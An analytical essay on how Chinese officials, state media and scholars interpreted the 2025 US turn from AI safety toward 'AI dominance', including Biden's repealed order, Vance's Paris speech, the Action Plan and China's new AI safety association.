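# How the 2025 US shift from AI safety to AI dominance changed Chinese commentary

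## What Washington changed in 2025 and what Chinese writers had suspected before

In 2025 the United States government made global dominance the declared goal of its artificial intelligence (AI) policy, which had previously centred on safety. In January President Donald Trump repealed his predecessor Joe Biden's main AI safety order. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about safety, and in July the White House published a strategy subtitled "Winning the Race". China was the obvious rival, and Chinese officials, state media, scholars and industry figures commented on the change as it happened.

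In 2023 and 2024, Chinese writers had already argued that the United States was using its lead in AI to keep China down. One version of this suspicion was that warnings about AI safety might be another way to slow a competitor. AI safety here means preventing serious harm from powerful AI systems, including their use in making weapons and the chance that people lose control of them. Washington tested this suspicion in 2025 by dropping the warnings while continuing to compete, but the result is not obvious. The shift could confirm that America had wanted supremacy all along. It could also weaken part of the charge, since a government has little use for a pretext it mocks in public. Or its main effect could be to give China an opening to present itself as the responsible power.

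### Two suspicions

Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism and communication, and Yao Haolong, a master's student in international relations, expressed the broader suspicion in an article on ChatGPT and national security for the *Journal of International Security Studies*. Arcesati and Creemers, two European specialists on Chinese technology policy, discussed the article in *Chinese Assessments of AI* on 2 April 2024. Huang and Yao argued that the United States had come to use its AI leadership to maintain its hegemony. They expected a monopolistic world of AI "haves and have-nots" and doubted that China could easily overtake the United States. They proposed that China respond to what they called the US-led "Technology Democratic Alliance" by forming regional organisations of its own, sharing training data and technology with other countries, and helping them build infrastructure. Arcesati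 noted that such pessimism had become more common in China after Washington began to restrict sales of advanced chips.

This is the general containment reading, which holds that the United States is trying to hold back China's AI development by any means it has. Huang and Yao argue for it without relying on American talk about AI safety. They did worry about AI's dangers, including leaks of sensitive government data, crime, military uses and mass unemployment, but they still wanted China to have more of the technology.

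In the narrower safety-as-pretext reading, Western talk of AI safety is itself one of the means of containment, because warnings of catastrophe justify limits, and limits favour whoever is ahead, which is the United States. Anyone who accepts this reading also accepts the general one, but a Chinese scholar can firmly believe that the United States is trying to contain China and still think that the dangers of AI are real and that the American scientists who describe them are sincere.

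The narrower reading is much harder to find in a dated Chinese text from those two years. The closest evidence is second-hand and concerns a related fear, that China would be excluded from international AI governance. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reported on 27 August 2024 that Chinese officials had repeatedly expressed this concern. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) gave it as one reason China attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and signed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. He also thought China and the United States both had good reason to deeply distrust each other's intentions on AI safety.

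An official who fears exclusion from the rule-making believes that the rules will matter and may be unfair, but need not believe that anyone invented the dangers. This fear therefore falls short of the charge that safety is a pretext. With such a weak baseline, it will be hard to measure whether that charge became more or less common after the US shift.

The same evidence can affect the two readings differently. Suppose Washington goes quiet about safety but keeps its limits on chips. The general containment reading still holds and may even look stronger, because the rivalry is now in the open. The pretext reading is harder to defend, because a government that wants to hold China back loses a respectable justification when it ridicules it. Someone who holds this reading can reply that the pretext had stopped working, or had started to bind American companies as well. That reply is coherent,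 but it treats both the presence and the absence of safety talk as support for the theory, so it is no longer clear what would count against it. A sentence such as "the shift proved Beijing right" can refer to either reading, so any account of what 2025 did to Chinese opinion has to distinguish between them.

The pretext reading had a further problem even before Trump's return. By 2024 some of China's most eminent scientists had adopted the warnings themselves. Sheehan's examples include Wen Gao, who directed a major AI laboratory and is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper about systems that improve themselves until they far surpass human abilities, which concluded that without sufficient countermeasures the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic". Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won computer science's Turing Award,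 joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in October 2023 on a paper about extreme risks. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a major policy document, the decision of the Third Plenum. The pretext reading has to either treat these scientists and Party leaders as dupes of American strategy or ignore them.

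It is unclear how much they shared with their Western colleagues, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan notes that when China's internet regulator required "safety/security evaluations" of recommendation algorithms, the purpose was to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights, not to address extreme risks. The China Media Project, in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI diverge in fundamental ways. In an interview with the China Media Project after the Third Plenum, Sheehan said he thought the Party's use of the word, which had mostly referred to ideological security and political stability, had moved closer to the Western sense over the previous year. Both views can be right, but a Chinese official who contrasts China's care for *anquan* with America's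 neglect of safety may be comparing two different things. Chinese policy advisers also like to argue for faster development by quoting an old Party phrase about *anquan*, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

### Biden's order and its repeal

Executive orders are a president's binding instructions to federal agencies. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions that it assigned to over 50 federal entities. The first of its eight principles is that AI "must be safe and secure" (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

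In practice, companies that planned to build the most powerful models had to report to the government on their training runs, their protection of the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do something harmful. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, this requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The dangers Biden had in mind included help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" by the system itself.

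Biden also wanted the United States to be ahead, writing that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead". But he took leadership to include building safeguards, and promised to promote safety principles "with other nations, including our competitors". That phrase is the closest the statement of principles comes to mentioning China.

Section 4.2(c) would have interested a suspicious reader in Beijing more. Under the heading "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI", Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The companies would have to identify and report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have the same duty and would also have to verify their customers' identities. The section did not stop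 anyone from training a model. Its legal basis was an existing emergency over cyberattacks, and it applied to all foreigners, not only Chinese. Still, it put the monitoring of foreign AI development inside a safety order, which makes it about the strongest American evidence for the view that safety was a pretext.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 as part of a list of repeals, according to the notes to the US Code in the legal database Counsel Stack. Three days later he replaced it with Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order is less than two pages long. Its policy section commits the country "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order sets no safety aim, and the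 word "safe" appears only in the title of the order it replaced. Trump asked for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

China does not appear in the order either. Most of it is procedural. Presidential advisers were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, the agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance, and the advisers were to submit an action plan within 180 days.

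### Vance in Paris

Vance explained the new attitude at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He later said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that it would be won with power plants and chip factories.

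Vance was slightly milder about dominance than Trump's order. He said the United States was the leader in AI, "and our administration plans to keep it that way", with the most powerful systems built at home on American chips. He invited other countries to become partners and to copy the American approach to regulation if it suited them. Much of the speech concerned Europe's digital rules, and the Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported it that way. The United States did not sign the summit's closing document, but China did.

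Vance did not name China in his passage about it, but few people in the hall can have doubted which country he meant. He spoke of "hostile foreign adversaries" who had used AI for censorship and surveillance, and of authoritarian regimes that had stolen the technology to strengthen their militaries. He promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He also cited the cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment that such regimes export, and warned that a deal with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

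Vance's argument about incumbents matters more for the Chinese debate than his remark about hand-wringing. He said that the loudest demands for regulation very often come from companies that already have an advantage in the market, and that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments ought to ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The safety-as-pretext reading is almost the same argument, applied to countries. Vance did not apply it to the United States, the incumbent among nations, but the country's second-highest official had now said of American firms that those who are ahead can use safety talk as a weapon.

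### The Action Plan

The plan that Trump had ordered came out on 23 July 2025 under the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by quoting Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race, which America won. It also praises Trump for rescinding "the Biden Administration's dangerous actions", using for the attempt to regulate AI a word that Washington had used in 2023 for the technology itself.

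On the same day, Trump signed an order on AI exports. According to George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), its aim is worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models" to strengthen ties with allies and "secure our continued technological dominance". Vivek Chilukuri, annotating the plan for the Washington think tank CNAS in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), pointed out the tension between publicly calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology when foreign capitals were already anxious about depending on American cloud providers. That tension would help Chinese diplomats who had an alternative to offer.

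The plan also names China, unlike Trump's January order and the Paris passage on adversaries. One mention is a complaint that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s "while China has rapidly built out their grid". Others concern Chinese influence abroad and tests of Chinese models. The plan calls for tighter enforcement of chip export controls to deny "foreign adversaries" access to advanced computing.

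The break was less sharp than it may appear. *Winning the AI Race?* (Hine and Floridi, 2025) argues that the plan continues a strategy of American AI leadership pursued by several administrations, and that its real novelty is culture-war material such as the demand for "ideologically neutral" systems. This is persuasive as an account of policy towards China, since Biden had already sought to lead in AI and restricted chip exports. The argument is weaker on Chinese suspicions of safety talk. Between October 2023 and July 2025, the White House went from putting safety first and offering to work on it with competitors to putting dominance first and making no such offer. That change is relevant to the reading of safety talk as a pretext, while the continuity in the rivalry is relevant to the more general reading of US policy as containment.

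### What survived

The plan still included safety work, though it gave the word "safety" less prominence. Its introduction includes a duty to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", so developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme, led by the Defense Department's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attack.

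The plan gives a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Another section recommends screening the customers of companies that make synthetic genetic material. Biden's order had listed several of the same dangers, but the reasons for addressing them had changed. The plan treats unpredictable models chiefly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other high-stakes work, and it has no counterpart to Biden's promise of safety work with competitors. It also only makes recommendations to federal agencies and appropriates no money, so it is evidence that the White House thought evaluations should continue, but not that Washington "still funds" them.

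Some of the surviving work is aimed directly at China. CAISI was to test Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. In 2023 an American safety programme had mentioned competitors as possible partners, but in 2025 the American government played down safety, kept the testing, and included Chinese models in it by name. There are ordinary security reasons to check foreign software for backdoors, but someone who already believed safety was a pretext could find more support in that list of tasks than in anything Biden signed.

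The contest over international rules also survived. The plan's section "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" begins by listing such bodies, including the United Nations, the G7 and the OECD. China belongs to neither of the last two. The complaints that follow are that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulations, or "vague 'codes of conduct'" at odds with American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Only the last complaint concerns China. *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, published by Tech Policy Press, concluded that the administration was apparently more annoyed by the regulations than by the Chinese, and the text supports this. Still, the section's title alone would probably have confirmed the fears of a Chinese official who had worried in 2024 about exclusion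 from global governance.

### Who speaks in Chinese commentary

No single text represents China's view of these events, and there may be no settled official view on the most powerful future AI systems. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, from AI Frontiers, found "no coherent, state-led narrative around transformative AI in China at present". It therefore matters who is speaking and in what setting.

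A foreign ministry spokesperson's reply to a reporter has the most authority but often the least content. The ministry stands behind the wording, so the reply is good evidence of what the Chinese government wants foreigners to hear that day, but poor evidence of what officials think about AI. Spokespeople also reuse phrases for years. Repeating one the morning after an American announcement doesn't show a change of mind, and new wording is better evidence of one.

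The *Global Times* is a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. Its articles do not commit the government to anything, but they show which criticisms of the United States are acceptable and likely to please readers. The English edition shows which of those criticisms the editors want to send abroad. The paper quotes scholars who suit the article, so agreement among five of them is not independent confirmation. The *People's Daily* deserves more attention. After the Third Plenum, it published an article calling for research into "frontier safety technology", although the official explainer had not mentioned frontier risks. Sheehan could therefore use the article as a clue to what the leadership meant by AI safety.

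Journal papers are weaker as statements of policy but far better as reasoning. Their authors sign them, set out an argument, and can go a little beyond the official line. Scholars also have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States. Sheehan explains that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, while business leaders are less eager than their American counterparts to shape public debate. Lan Xue, a scholar of technology policy who co-signed the 2023 paper on extreme risks, chaired the committee behind the science ministry's 2021 AI ethics norms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that acts as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, back to a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. Not every journal article is influential, though. Huang and Yao's paper, by a journalism professor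 and a master's student, is evidence that the general containment reading was circulating, but not that anyone in power had adopted it.

Former officials fall somewhere between ministry spokespeople and university scholars. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, can argue more freely than a spokesperson but rarely strays far from the official position. *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* cites China's signature at Bletchley and a July 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building, which China led and more than 140 countries supported. The title alone shows that Fu takes AI safety seriously and sees geopolitics as an obstacle to it.

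Online discussion reaches the most people, but it distorts the Western arguments it relays. AI Frontiers examined 61 Chinese sources on well-known Western essays about advanced AI and found that 85% took no position on them. The sources also tended to soften or leave out passages that named China or the Party as an adversary. Chinese readers may therefore see an American argument without its hostile parts, so a calm reaction is weak evidence that they would find the original inoffensive.

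Attendees' notes, the accounts that visitors write after a conference or private meeting in China, are the weakest evidence. They are sometimes also the most interesting, because people say things in conversation that they would not publish. The notes depend on one listener's memory, and perhaps on an interpreter, and they usually don't name the speaker. Visitors who go to China to talk about AI safety also tend to meet Chinese people who want to talk about it. Their notes can therefore show that some informed people hold a view, but not how common it is.

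## The first Chinese reactions, at the Paris summit of February 2025

The two most prominent Chinese speakers had already spoken when Vance gave his speech in Paris on 11 February 2025. Their remarks show China's position before he publicly dismissed safety. Only statements from that date onwards can count as responses to him.

### Before Vance spoke

The Chinese government had set out its position three weeks earlier. On 21 January, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a very likely but neglected danger. This was the first use of the term for international AI competition, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Ding, one of the Party's seven top leaders, said China would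 not compete recklessly and compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. He had probably finished the speech before the repeal, so China was probably planning to present itself as the careful power even before US policy changed.

Fu Ying spoke on 10 February on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, at a forum that the Tony Blair Institute held alongside the summit. Her research centre at Tsinghua University, CISS, published an account five days later as *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Asked how the Chinese see the risks of AI, she described two levels. The first is the application of AI, which banks, hospitals and city governments are adopting quickly and which needs regulation and technical fixes for the resulting problems. The second is the development of the technology itself, including artificial general intelligence, a system as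 capable as people across most mental work. She said Chinese scientists broadly share their foreign colleagues' views on these future risks.

Fu raised the third level when asked about China and the United States. She said few people saw much promise in cooperation, so geopolitical interference could be considered a further AI safety concern. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in Beijing in 2019 that if the two countries worked together with the rest of humanity, people would find a way to keep AI under control. If countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, the machines were more likely to gain the upper hand. Geopolitical interference differs from risks such as a faulty medical system or a model that escapes control because it would stop governments from dealing with them.

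Fu's second argument for cooperation is less convincing. She argued that because American companies lead in frontier research and China leads in applying AI in the real economy, combining the two would be the best path to safe and responsible use. She appealed to history but gave no example, and it isn't clear why the combination would make AI safer as well as more widespread.

Fu clearly blamed the United States. The English account of her remarks refers to "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress". The Chinese version, Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), is harsher and refers to a technology "blockade and suppression" (封锁和打压). This is the general containment reading, but it is nearly the opposite of the pretext reading, because Fu accepted that the dangers were real and accused Washington of making them worse by shutting China out. Her complaint didn't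 depend on whether an American president talked about safety. Her article in the *South China Morning Post*, based on the same remarks, came out on 12 February, the day after Vance's speech. She doesn't mention him in it, but she does recall Xi Jinping telling Trump, then president-elect, that the two countries had broad space for cooperation.

Fu's view of safety happened to suit Chinese industry on the question of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio worried that bad actors could misuse them. Fu replied that openness helps people find and repair flaws, and that the opacity of some large companies' models was more concerning. Many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese, so an American sceptic could call her argument a pretext, the same charge made against Western warnings.

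Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing addressed the summit on the same day as Fu. *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Zhang had called for AI for good, widely shared benefits and better global governance, and had said China always took part with "a highly responsible attitude". Officials had used most of these phrases before, so Zhang's rank was more informative than his words. China had sent a vice minister to the Bletchley summit in 2023, whereas Zhang sat on the 24-member Politburo and came as Xi's special representative.

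Vance may have left a dinner for heads of state that evening as Zhang began praising trade and the United Nations. *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*, an article on the Turkish news site Harici, relays this account from *The Telegraph*, which relied on one French journalist who was in the room, Dominique Seux. If the account is right, the two governments were at odds in Paris over trade and multilateral institutions before anyone had argued about AI safety.

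### The launch of CnAISDA

On 11 February, while Vance and other leaders addressed the summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an official side event. Lan Xue chaired the event and Andrew Yao spoke. According to Tsinghua AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), Xue introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the Chinese side in dealings with other such institutes. More than 150 people registered on site, and over 140,000 watched online through outlets including Sohu and Weibo.

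CnAISDA was a network of eight existing bodies rather than an institute in the British or American sense. Its members were Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two think tanks with ties to the industry ministry. Four months later, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reported that the network seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Several of CnAISDA's members already tested AI models, but the network itself did not.

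Fu said in Paris that organizing as a loose network allowed everyone to take part. Singer and colleagues add that it spared the government from choosing among several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had apparently bid to become China's safety institute. The network's relationship with the government was also vague. Fu said it had government support, but Concordia AI noted in the spring that no government representative had yet endorsed it in public, though state media had covered it extensively.

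The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety abroad and development at home. That is plausible, but the organisers did not use the English order consistently. Tsinghua's own English report has "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" in the last paragraph.

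The six-point initiative that the network handed out at the launch is better evidence, because it exists in both languages. Both versions make the United Nations the central forum, give safety institutes a role beside it and call on the leading countries to help others build capacity. Both also mention AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The English text proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for such systems, while the Chinese text calls only for early warning, without thresholds. The English is therefore slightly more concrete about safety, but the founders raised catastrophic risks with Chinese readers too.

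The association was planned before Vance spoke, so its launch was not a response to him. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had shown a slide that gave it almost the same name at the United Nations in September 2024. Its website was already online when DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it on 6 February. Its founders were addressing the international network of safety institutes, which had first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network had ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China. The association gave Chinese scientists a counterpart to the American institute, and they presented it on the day Vance said he had not come to talk about safety.

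At least one person at the launch might have agreed with Vance about regulation. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, said that the purpose of paying attention to security was to create good conditions for innovation, "rather than using security as an excuse to sacrifice development". Shen was talking about how China drafts its own laws, not accusing a foreign government. But some people in China evidently worried that safety could become an excuse in domestic policy, and they could still help to launch a safety body.

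### The statement and the spokesman's reply

China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The signatories, about 60 countries and international organisations, agreed that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also promised to bridge digital divides (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), a theme China had long promoted at the United Nations.

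China's signature is weak evidence that it cared more about safety than the countries that refused to sign. Concordia AI judged that the statement mainly promoted AI development and that the summit had failed to produce concrete safety protocols like those from Bletchley and Seoul. The statement also praised China's UN resolution on capacity-building and listed the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as a milestone, so China gave up little by signing. Britain's reason for refusing was not that it wanted less safety. CGTN (2025), China's international state broadcaster, quoted a spokesperson for the prime minister who complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security.

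China officially answered Vance on 12 February, and the full exchange is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025). A reporter from the news agency AFP asked Guo about the American refusal to sign and about Vance's claims that "authoritarian regimes" used AI to control their citizens and subsidised cheap technology for export.

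Guo answered the first two points indirectly, saying China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" (a response to the word "authoritarian") and "politicizing trade and tech issues" (a response to the complaint about exports). Guo did not address the claim that authoritarian governments use AI to control their own people, or the American refusal to sign. The rest of the reply was about China's support for its companies, open-source technology and developing countries.

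Guo did not mention Vance's dismissal of safety. AFP had not asked about it, so the omission proves little, but Guo had an obvious chance to exploit the remark if he wanted to. He came closest when he said that China takes "the safety and security of AI seriously". A listener could hear a contrast with Vance in that, but Guo presented it as something China had stressed more than once and expressed support for innovation in the same sentence.

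In the reply, Guo objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", meaning that Washington cites security where it has other motives. The objection was to the grounds for restricting Chinese technology, not to warnings about what AI might do, so it does not show that Beijing saw AI safety as a pretext. The two are easy to confuse because *anquan* means both "security" and "safety".

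### State media

Chinese newspapers were blunter. A China Daily editorial, which a Macau newspaper reprinted in shortened form, noted that Vance had put growth ahead of safety, but its main conclusion was that his government was turning AI into "a decisive battlefield" in a new Cold War. It treated his warning about regimes that weaponise AI as ironic. The editorial is an early form of the view that the shift confirmed that the US was trying to contain China, but it does not suggest that earlier safety talk had been insincere.

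Two scholars quoted in the *Global Times* agreed. In *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025), Shen Yi of Fudan University called hegemony the main barrier to advancing AI. Zhang Linghan, a law scholar and member of a UN advisory body on AI who attended the summit, told the newspaper that accusations against Chinese technology came from bias. Newsgd's *World leaders seek common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025) carried both scholars' comments and also reported Zhang's call for equal rights and a stronger voice for developing countries.

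Within two days, the idea that China had gained an opening was on the front page of *China Daily*'s global edition. *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025) reported on 13 February that, with the United States absent from the pledge, analysts thought China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had "greater relevance", though the initiative itself had not changed. *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025), published in *Science and Technology Daily* on 1 March, compared the two countries. It took Vance's speech as proof that the United States meant to strengthen its dominance, and said that China "sees benefiting humanity as its standpoint". It also described the European leaders as competitors in the same race, which made China look better than Europe as well as the United States.

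But state media had been casting China in this role before Vance gave them material for it. Global Times' *Hope Paris summit opens a new chapter in global AI cooperation* (2025), an editorial published just after midnight on 10 February, said that foreign media were closely following how China would continue to play a part in global AI governance.

All these articles are in English and aimed at foreign readers. Fu's remarks did appear in Chinese, but she made them before Vance spoke. These sources therefore don't show how the Chinese-language press treated his speech that week.

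### One attendee's notes

The Chinese writer of the newsletter Geopolitechs attended several side events and published a less guarded account of their impressions after returning home. The writer gives no names or numbers, but expresses doubts that no spokesman would have voiced.

Some of the Chinese attendees were shocked that Vance had attacked European-style regulation. Many had assumed that the United States and the European Union agreed on how to govern AI safety, and they now saw a rift between allies. Their surprise could have led to an argument against the pretext reading, because Vance had mocked the supposed pretext in front of the Europeans it was meant to win over. The writer does not make that connection, and nobody in the Chinese commentary of that week argued that the speech had weakened the charge of a pretext.

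The attendees also discussed whether China could benefit. Some speculated that the transatlantic quarrel would allow closer cooperation between China and Europe on AI, but most were sceptical because of the deep ideological and policy differences between the two. *China Daily* was much more hopeful on its front page.

The longest-held grievance in the notes concerns the network of safety institutes. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation believed the United States had long tried to isolate China from the global governance of AI, above all by drawing Europe into its camp. The delegation saw the network under Biden as "essentially an effort to standardize AI model evaluations and red teaming within the West", which would create a de facto system of regulation without China. If the institutes agree on how to test a model, their tests may become the standard that every developer has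 to meet, including developers from countries that had no part in writing the tests.

This is the closest that the Chinese commentary on Paris comes to the safety-as-pretext reading, since it treats an AI safety institution as a means of keeping China out. But like the fear of exclusion that Sheehan reported in 2024, it is not a claim that anybody made up the dangers. Elsewhere in the notes, some attendees expect the safety debate to cool until scientists can produce stronger evidence that existential risks are imminent or already here. They would have no reason to wait for evidence if they thought the whole subject was an American trick.

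The facts also support the accusation only in part. Kenya, Singapore, Japan and South Korea were among the network's first members, so it was not simply Western, and individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings. China had no safety institute to send at the time. DigiChina reported that observers disagreed about why China was absent. Some suspected the organisers wanted only like-minded partners. Others thought the Chinese bureaucracy had moved slowly, or that officials had feared the embarrassment of setting up an institute and not being invited.

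Geopolitechs said it was unclear what the Trump administration would do with the American institute and the network, but expected that "the overall direction is unlikely to change significantly". That expectation makes sense only if excluding China was settled American policy and Biden's concern with safety was incidental to it. Someone who believed this would have learned little about China from Vance's speech, which was mainly news about Europe.

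The writer worried about what China might do next. Some Chinese experts feared that exclusion would push China to build its own standards and frameworks in opposition to the West, and that AI governance would split into blocs as internet and data governance had. The writer called this "not an ideal outcome for anyone" and did not welcome it as a chance for Chinese leadership.

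## The view that the shift confirmed American containment

The visitor who came home from Paris expecting little change in American policy did not explain why, but Chinese scholars set out the reasoning over the next eighteen months. In 2025, Washington stopped promoting AI safety and began to name dominance as its goal, but it kept restricting the technology China could buy. Because the restrictions continued without the safety language, these scholars concluded that holding China back had been the purpose all along, under Biden as well as Trump.

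Cai Cuihong, who studies American technology policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, states this view most plainly. In an interview, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai said that Trump's repeal of some of Biden's AI orders "in no sense represents a relaxation of technology competition with China". Trump's first administration focused mostly on who might get hold of a technology, and it acted against single companies such as Huawei. Biden's officials focused on what limits a country's AI capability and tried to control every step towards it, from chip design to model training. Trump's second administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American AI. Cai thinks all three administrations started from the premise that China is America's most important rival in AI, so Americans argue only about how to compete and what to sacrifice.

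This case is strong partly because it relies on things anyone can check, such as export rules and published strategies. It could hold even if some American officials are not hostile to China, since it requires only that policy towards China was much the same under two presidents who agree on little else.

### What Washington kept and what it dropped

Lu Chuanying, a professor of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Cai Yue, a doctoral student there, made this argument in the most detail. Their paper appeared in the October 2025 issue of the Chinese academic *Pacific Journal*, which gave it the English title "Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition". The journal received a first version on 8 July, two weeks before the Action Plan came out, so Lu and Cai probably formed their view before they could use the plan as evidence.

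Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, compared three American administrations in a table of eight rows. These four matter most for the argument:

| | Trump, first term | Biden | Trump, second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic focus | Global leadership, early standards, training talent | Safety, ethics and civil rights, with export controls and other hard measures to keep technological dominance | "America First", dominance of the global market, stronger competition with China |
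| Regulation | Fewer obstacles to AI development | A framework of responsibility | Deregulation, though memoranda still require risk management |
| Safety and ethics | Innovation balanced against privacy, safety and freedom | High priority | Less emphasis on general ethical demands, more on specific high-risk areas |
| Export controls | Protection of technology | Strict controls on chips and models | Tighter controls on China, and worldwide expansion of the American industry |

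Trump's second term reverses Biden's course on regulation and safety but goes further in the same direction on exports. Lu and Cai explain that the administration keeps any policy tool that makes American AI more competitive and weakens or abolishes rules it regards as obstacles. Biden had pursued both technological advantage and rules for governing the technology, and Trump kept only the first. In their view, this strengthened an existing American logic of "maintaining the lead by suppressing rivals" and deepened a containment policy that Washington had already followed for several years.

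They concede that the break with safety was incomplete. Two memoranda from the White House budget office, M-25-21 and M-25-22, kept part of the earlier framework for managing risk. Lu and Cai conclude that the administration could not turn its rhetoric directly into policy because it wanted to satisfy industry but also to avoid the dangers of having no rules. That is a fair reading, but it complicates the first step of the argument, because some of the safety work, like the export controls, continued after the administration dropped the safety language.

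### From a lead to a fixed gap

The second step is a change in America's aim, which Lu and Cai say moved from "keep leading" (继续领先) to "lock in the gap" (锁死差距). While American models were a generation ahead, Washington could be content with staying in front. Then Chinese developers caught up. Lu and Cai's main example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model that they say came close to the best Western systems with a twentieth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Once the two sides' models performed about equally well, a small lead no longer gave the United States much security, so it tried to make the gap permanent by cutting China off from the resources needed to close it.

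They think American methods have changed to match. Biden's officials described their controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning severe restrictions on a few technologies. Lu and Cai say this has become a "big yard" with "deep walls" (大院深墙) that now covers companies, finance, computing power and people. As evidence they cite the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. By their count it had 3,163 entries in late September 2025. They also say that Washington began controlling research papers and academic exchanges in March 2025, but they cite no source.

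They date the change unreliably. They credit the Trump administration with tightening "Buy American" rules in February 2024, when Biden was president. They cite the defence budget for fiscal year 2025 as evidence of the new aim, but that fiscal year began in October 2024. Another of their examples, a Justice Department rule on sending personal data to China, dates from 8 January 2025, twelve days before Trump took office. These errors matter because each example is better evidence that Biden was already restricting China than that Trump started something new.

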